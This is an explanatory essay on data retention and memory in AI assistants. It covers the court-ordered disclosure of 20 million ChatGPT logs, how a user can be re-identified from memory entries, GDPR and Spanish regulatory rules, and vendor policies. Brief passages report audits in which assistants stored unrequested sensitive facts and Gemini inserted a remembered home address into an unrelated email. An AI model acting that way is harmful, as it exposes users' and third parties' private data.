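The newspapers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and eventually accepted a random sample of 20 million, dated between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI used a program to remove names, contact details and other identifying information from the sample, then offered to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations. The newspapers estimated that between 200 and 1,200 of the 20 million might contain their material. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and later explained that the conversations without the newspapers'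 material were relevant to OpenAI's defence.

In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued first that its program did not remove private details that don't identify anyone, such as medical information, source code or a trading strategy. Second, it argued that someone might still trace a conversation to a person, citing the AOL search logs, in which *Times* reporters had identified a user. It also pointed out that the *Times* had resisted handing over its own ChatGPT logs because of the private information in them.

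The newspaper answered that "no ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk". A spokesperson quoted by The American Bazaar said that OpenAI itself had anonymised the chats and that a protective order restricted their use. Only the newspapers' outside lawyers and technical consultants were to have access.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as reported in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). He found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the conversations. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has since complied.

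The comparison with AOL is weaker than OpenAI suggested. The reporters had many searches by the same user to combine, whereas the ChatGPT sample came from tens of billions of logs. If there were 20 billion, the sample would contain one conversation in a thousand, and a user with 500 conversations would have a 39% chance of appearing in it and a 9% chance of appearing more than once. Even if a code linked each person's conversations, the sample would usually not contain a second one to link.

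A single conversation can still be enough to identify someone, as the re-identified interviews with scientists showed, and a request for help with a CV reveals even more. The *Times* was therefore wrong to say that nobody's privacy was at risk. Limiting who could read the chats protected users better than removing names did. But those limits do not resolve OpenAI's concern about private details, because a trading strategy can lose its value as soon as an outsider reads it, no matter who wrote it.

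OpenAI's argument that removing names cannot guarantee anonymity when lawyers hold the conversations also applies when OpenAI holds them. The company told the court that it always de-identifies conversations before analysing their content, and gave the example of a million messages prepared for a study of how people use ChatGPT. It says that none of the researchers could read the messages.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A court can order a company to hand over only the conversations the company still has. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected so much data or kept it longer than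 necessary.

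## What an AI assistant may keep, and on what terms

Suppose an AI assistant has saved one memory entry about a user: a nurse, aged 43, with twins, in a particular town of 20,000 adults. The entry contains no name. If 2% of the town's adults are nurses, 1.5% are 43 and 2% have twins, the number of people one would expect to fit is

20,000 × 0.02 × 0.015 × 0.02 = 0.12.

The user herself fits. The chance that none of the other residents does is e^(−0.12), or 89%, so the entry probably isolates her.

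These shares are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the three facts are independent, but a 43-year-old is more likely to be a working nurse than an 80-year-old. If 3% of the town's 43-year-olds were nurses and 4% of those nurses had twins, the figure would rise to 0.36, and the chance that she is the only one would fall to 70%. A colleague who saw the entry would probably recognise her either way.

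### Who can identify her

The company that runs the assistant can usually identify a user from a memory entry without combining attributes, because the entry belongs to an account. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, for example, lists identity and contact data among the information that users provide. Everything in the account's memory is therefore personal data for the company, even an entry like "prefers short answers" that fits millions of people. If someone used the assistant without an account, a cookie that connected them to their memory would still let the company recognise them, which is enough to make the memory personal data under the EDPB's reading.

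Suppose the company gives an outside researcher abroad a list of memory entries, without account details and with the towns removed. In a country of 20 million adults, the same shares would leave 120 people who fit her entry. Under the relative test, the entry could then be anonymous for the researcher but still personal data for the company. If the towns were still in the list, the researcher could look for her on the local hospital's website, or have a language model do it.

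The nurse also needs to know which organisation is responsible. When people use Claude for themselves, Anthropic may be the controller. When Anthropic's commercial services process data only on behalf of a business customer, Anthropic treats the customer as the controller. A nurse whose hospital supplies the assistant would therefore normally send her requests to the hospital.

### A purpose, a legal basis and a time limit

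The GDPR allows a company to remember that someone is a nurse, but the company must have a specific purpose and a legal basis for pursuing it, keep no more data than the purpose needs, and set a point at which it will delete the data.

OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists personalisation and the prevention of fraud and misuse among the company's purposes. The entry about the nurse could help with personalisation but would hardly help prevent fraud or misuse. Even for personalisation, how much the assistant needs depends on the task. To plan her meals, it needs the facts that she works shifts and cooks for a family, but not her age or town. A company can test this by removing one fact at a time and checking whether the answers get worse.

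A contract is one of three plausible legal bases, because someone who signs up for an assistant with a memory expects it to remember things. But in a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice held that a company can rely on a contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and it doubted that personalised content met that standard. An assistant's memory may not meet it either, because the assistant can answer most questions without knowing, for example, that the user has twins.

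A second legal basis is consent, which requires a clear affirmative act, so a company can't claim that users consented by leaving memory on when it was on by default. The third is the company's *legitimate interests*, which it must weigh against the user's interests and rights. This is probably the most realistic basis for remembering ordinary preferences by default, and the argument for it is stronger if users can easily see the stored entries and switch memory off.

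The GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period. The company has to choose a period that fits the purpose and tell users what it is, or at least how it decides. An entry saying that the nurse is looking for a birthday present for her twins stops being useful after the birthday, so keeping it for as long as the account exists is hard to justify.

### Health facts, stated or inferred

The rules are stricter for health data. A company can store it only under one of a short list of exceptions, which doesn't include contract or legitimate interests. For an assistant's memory, the exception most likely to apply is explicit consent. The nurse would have a good reason to write "remember that I have coeliac disease", since an assistant that forgot could suggest a recipe that makes her ill. Her request would come close to explicit consent if the company has explained what it will do with the information.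 If she only mentions the disease while asking about lunch, she has not agreed to let the company store that information long-term.

An assistant can also infer an illness that nobody has mentioned. If the nurse often asks how to time insulin doses around night shifts, the assistant may save "User has diabetes". Such entries are risky for the company because the Court of Justice has interpreted health data broadly. In 2024 it ruled that the details customers enter when they order medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and may be for someone else.

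The nurse's questions were about a patient, so the entry is also wrong. She can have it corrected, but only if she finds out about it. Until then, the assistant may adapt its advice to an illness she doesn't have. A company that stores only what users have asked it to remember avoids most of this problem, but its assistant adapts less to each user.

### Access, erasure and holders who cannot identify anyone

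The nurse's right to a copy covers all her personal data, wherever the company stores them. A list of memories in the settings does not fully answer her request if the assistant can also use facts missing from that list, as audits have found. Her right to erasure also covers more than the list. If the company deletes a memory but keeps the conversation it came from, the assistant could create the memory again. The company may refuse erasure in some cases, for example when it needs the data for a legal claim.

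Article 11 of the GDPR is of little help to the company, since the nurse can prove who she is by logging in. It is more relevant to the researcher, if the list is personal data for the researcher. The nurse would then have to show which entry is hers. A description is poor proof, because any colleague could write "I am the nurse with twins" and ask for a copy. The researcher could reasonably ask for something only she would know, such as the wording and date of the original conversation.

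### Facts about other people

Suppose the nurse asks the assistant, "My colleague Ines Holt is drinking again. How do I bring it up?" Holt has no account and does not know that the company now holds information about her health.

The GDPR does not apply to people's purely personal or household activities, which would normally include a private request for advice about a colleague. But in 2003 the Court of Justice ruled that a Swedish church volunteer's web page about her colleagues was not a purely personal activity, because it was published to the whole internet. The page mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot. A ward manager who used the assistant to keep notes on staff would also fall outside the exemption, because that is work.

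The exemption protects the nurse but not the company. Under Recital 18 of the GDPR, the regulation applies to those who provide the means for personal or household activities. A company could plausibly argue that it only stores what its users tell it to store when the nurse has asked it to keep a note. That argument is much less plausible for entries the assistant creates by itself, as it did with nearly all of the donated ChatGPT memories.

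The company then has a serious problem with its legal basis, because only Holt could give explicit consent to storing facts about her drinking. On a strict reading, the assistant could not process the nurse's question, which would make it useless for many ordinary problems. The Court faced a similar difficulty with search engines, which can't check every page for sensitive facts in advance. In 2019 it held that search engines must follow the rules on sensitive data within the limits of their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means when someone asks them to remove a link. By analogy, one could let the assistant answer the question. A lasting entry about Holt in somebody else's account is much harder to justify, since the company doesn't need it.

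Holt can't do much to protect herself once the fact is saved. To tell her about the entry, the company would have to work out which Ines Holt the nurse meant, then reveal that somebody had written about her. If she asked for a copy, the company would have to search the memories saved for other users and consider the nurse's privacy. Because these rights work badly for people who are only mentioned, the company should avoid saving the fact. The assistant could remember that the nurse prefers direct wording in difficult messages and leave out the colleague.

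### The Spanish guidance on memory

The most detailed official advice on this subject is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data-protection regulator, the AEPD. It covers organisations that use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It does not cover people's use of agents at home, but its principles come from the GDPR and apply to consumer assistants too.

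According to the guidance, a language model has no memory of its own, so someone has to add one and decide what goes into it. Short-term memory lasts for one task, while long-term memory carries over to later sessions and can include a continuously updated profile of the user.

Suppose the nurse's hospital uses one agent to plan shifts, answer complaints and sort applications for promotion. The AEPD wants the hospital to define what information is relevant to each task and to keep the tasks' memories separate. It describes designs ranging from a single store, where the agent selects what to use from everything it holds, to a memory divided by task, then by case within each task, and then by user. With the memory divided this way, information about the twins that the agent stored when the nurse asked for early shifts isn't available when it sorts applications for promotion.

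Keeping memories separate seems more dependable than a relevance rule. The AEPD suggests that an organisation could describe in a prompt what is relevant and let a language model apply the description, but the sensitive facts in the donated ChatGPT memories suggest that models don't apply such rules reliably. If the agent can't access the shift-planning memory, a misjudgement about relevance does less damage.

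The AEPD says an agent should retain only the minimum information it needs to work, whether about users, customers or third parties. In its example, an agent handles a customer's complaint and could store the case to deal better with the next one. The organisation has to ask whether the agent needs the customer's personal data for that, or only the solution. The AEPD recommends deadlines for each category of data, automatic expiry of unused entries and a way to switch off long-term storage. It notes that switching storage off is different from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored. The law firm Covington concludes on its blog, Inside Privacy, that keeping data "just in case" can conflict with the GDPR.

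The guidance also treats activity logs as a second, "shadow" memory. If the hospital's three tasks all use the same language model, the model's log can contain messages from all of them, combining data the hospital had kept separate. The AEPD therefore advises that a shared component should record only the origin and type of each request. The hospital can log the content separately for each task. The AEPD also suggests using one-time tokens to identify users to the components, so that an outside supplier would not have a stable code for each nurse.

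But an organisation that logs too little can't find out why its agent sent a patient's letter to the wrong address. The AEPD accepts that logs deter abuse and make checks possible, but it doesn't say how many days of logs would be enough. A hospital has to work that out from how long it usually takes to discover a mistake.

### Five ways to handle the entry

The company that runs the nurse's assistant has several options. In the table, "keep nothing" means the assistant treats each message as if it were the first.

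| Choice | Usefulness to the nurse | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing | Low: she has to explain her situation in every message | Very low, if the logs are also empty |
| Keep for the session | High for the current task, none for the next | Low: exposure ends with the session, apart from logs |
| Coarsen: "works shifts in health care, in her forties, has children" | Fairly high: advice can still suit her routine | Moderate: harder for an outsider to trace, but still in her account |
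| Keep in full for 90 days | High for anything that takes weeks | High at first, but old facts disappear |
| Keep in full with consent | Highest | Highest: every fact remains until she or the company deletes it |

Coarsening makes it much harder for an outsider who gets the entry without the account to identify her. If 10% of the town's adults work in health care, 15% are in their forties and half have children, 150 people would fit, on the same assumption of independence. But if further entries add two unrelated facts, each true of one person in ten, the expected number falls to 1.5. Coarsening doesn't make her any less identifiable to the company itself, although it does reduce what the company knows about her.

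An expiry date limits how much an assistant can accumulate. An assistant that saves two entries a week has 520 after five years, but only about 26 at any time if each is deleted after 90 days. A thief who copied the account's memory would then get a twentieth as much. The company has to apply the same limit to copies in conversations and logs, because expired entries could otherwise be stolen from there.

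Her consent gives the company a legal basis and lets her decide that the benefit is worth the risk, and she can withdraw it later. It does not change how easily someone could identify her from a stolen entry, and it does not cover Ines Holt.

For most purposes, the best choice is to combine two of these options. The assistant can use the exact facts during the session and afterwards keep only a coarse preference with an expiry date, such as "wants meals that reheat well after a night shift". This loses little, because the preference is what the assistant needs next time. Exact facts are worth keeping longer when a mistake would be dangerous, as with an allergy, but the assistant should ask the user before keeping them.

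### What developers tell their models

AI companies also publish policies that describe how their models should behave. These policies can be stricter than the law or omit things it requires, and the companies can change them at any time.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) tells models not to provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. For example, a model may give out the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number. OpenAI does not let users or businesses that build on its models override this rule. The spec also tells models to treat users' private content as confidential by default, and to consider whether an outside recipient is trustworthy before sending it to them. In an audit, Google's Gemini put a home address from memory into an unrelated email, which a model following this second rule would not have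 done.

These rules govern what a model discloses, not what the company stores. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads a directory of former students and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI says the model should comply because the user already has the information, so rearranging it adds very little risk. That is sensible for the table, but if the assistant then saved the phone numbers to its memory, it would create a new copy without the former students' knowledge.

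In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec its "formal framework for model behavior", but it acknowledges in the October version that the models in use do not yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes for December 2025 and August 2026. These mainly concern teenagers and how the assistant handles unsupported claims, and none of the changes described is about privacy.

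Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) protects users from the businesses that build products with Claude. Claude should by default never help with clearly illegal actions against users, including "unauthorized data collection or privacy violations", whatever the business has instructed. If a recipe app told Claude to secretly collect information about users' illnesses for an advertiser, Claude should refuse. The rule covers only clearly illegal actions, so it is of limited use in a dispute about whether an app needs someone's age.

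A product setting probably affects more people than either document. Since 25 August 2026, Claude's memory has left out topics such as health or beliefs unless the user chooses to include them, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Users can see, edit and delete each item. Memory is still on by default for individual users and off by default for organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans. The audit that found health facts in assistants' memories took place in June and July, so it did not test this setting.

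SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that the sensitive subjects the memory omits include race, ethnicity, gender identity, religion and political beliefs. These subjects overlap with the GDPR's special categories but don't match them exactly. For example, the GDPR lists trade-union membership but doesn't name gender identity. The setting comes closer to what European law requires than saving everything by default. A user who switches it on takes a deliberate step that helps show explicit consent for facts about herself. That step can't show consent from the colleagues and relatives she mentions. The original conversation may also still contain everything the memory leaves out.

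### The case for keeping more

Users often want an assistant that remembers them. If it kept no memory, the nurse would have to explain her shifts every week, and a person with a long illness would have to repeat a painful history. Companies have been moving toward assistants that remember. In May 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more personal, starting with paying users on the web. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the change could increase both people's reliance on ChatGPT and its access to their lives.

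This is a good argument for remembering some things, but it doesn't require a complete record. Most of the benefit to the nurse comes from a few facts about her routine, and a company can let her add more. Possible future usefulness doesn't justify keeping everything. It is the best argument for doing so, since it is hard to know in advance which details will be useful, but it applies equally to any data a company collects, and accepting it would leave the GDPR's requirement of a specific purpose with little meaning.

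Abuse detection is a stronger reason to keep whole conversations. Someone planning an attack could split the work into twenty questions, each harmless on its own, and ask them on different days. A company that deletes every message immediately may never see the pattern. For this reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), the company began in June 2026 to keep all messages to and from its most capable models for 30 days and then delete them automatically, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required otherwise. Business customers who could previously insist that Anthropic keep nothing could no longer do so with these models.

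In August OpenAI announced that it was testing a different approach for its business customers. The system looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined warning (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after introducing it, following objections from businesses (CX Today, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

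The reversal shows that customers can pressure a company, but not that detection works equally well without stored conversations. Deleting them can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. If a system checked a million accounts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, a thousand people would be under suspicion, and neither they nor the company could reread the messages to show the mistake. Each flag would itself be personal data, since it has to point to an account or a code before anyone can act on it.

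Even if a company needs to keep the messages for 30 days, that doesn't justify a longer memory. Investigators want everything from a short period, whereas personalisation needs a few facts for a long time. If the company used one store for both, it would keep everything for a long time, which neither purpose requires. It could instead keep the messages for 30 days in a separate log that the assistant can't read, and keep the nurse's preference for meals that reheat well in the assistant's memory until that entry expires or she removes it.
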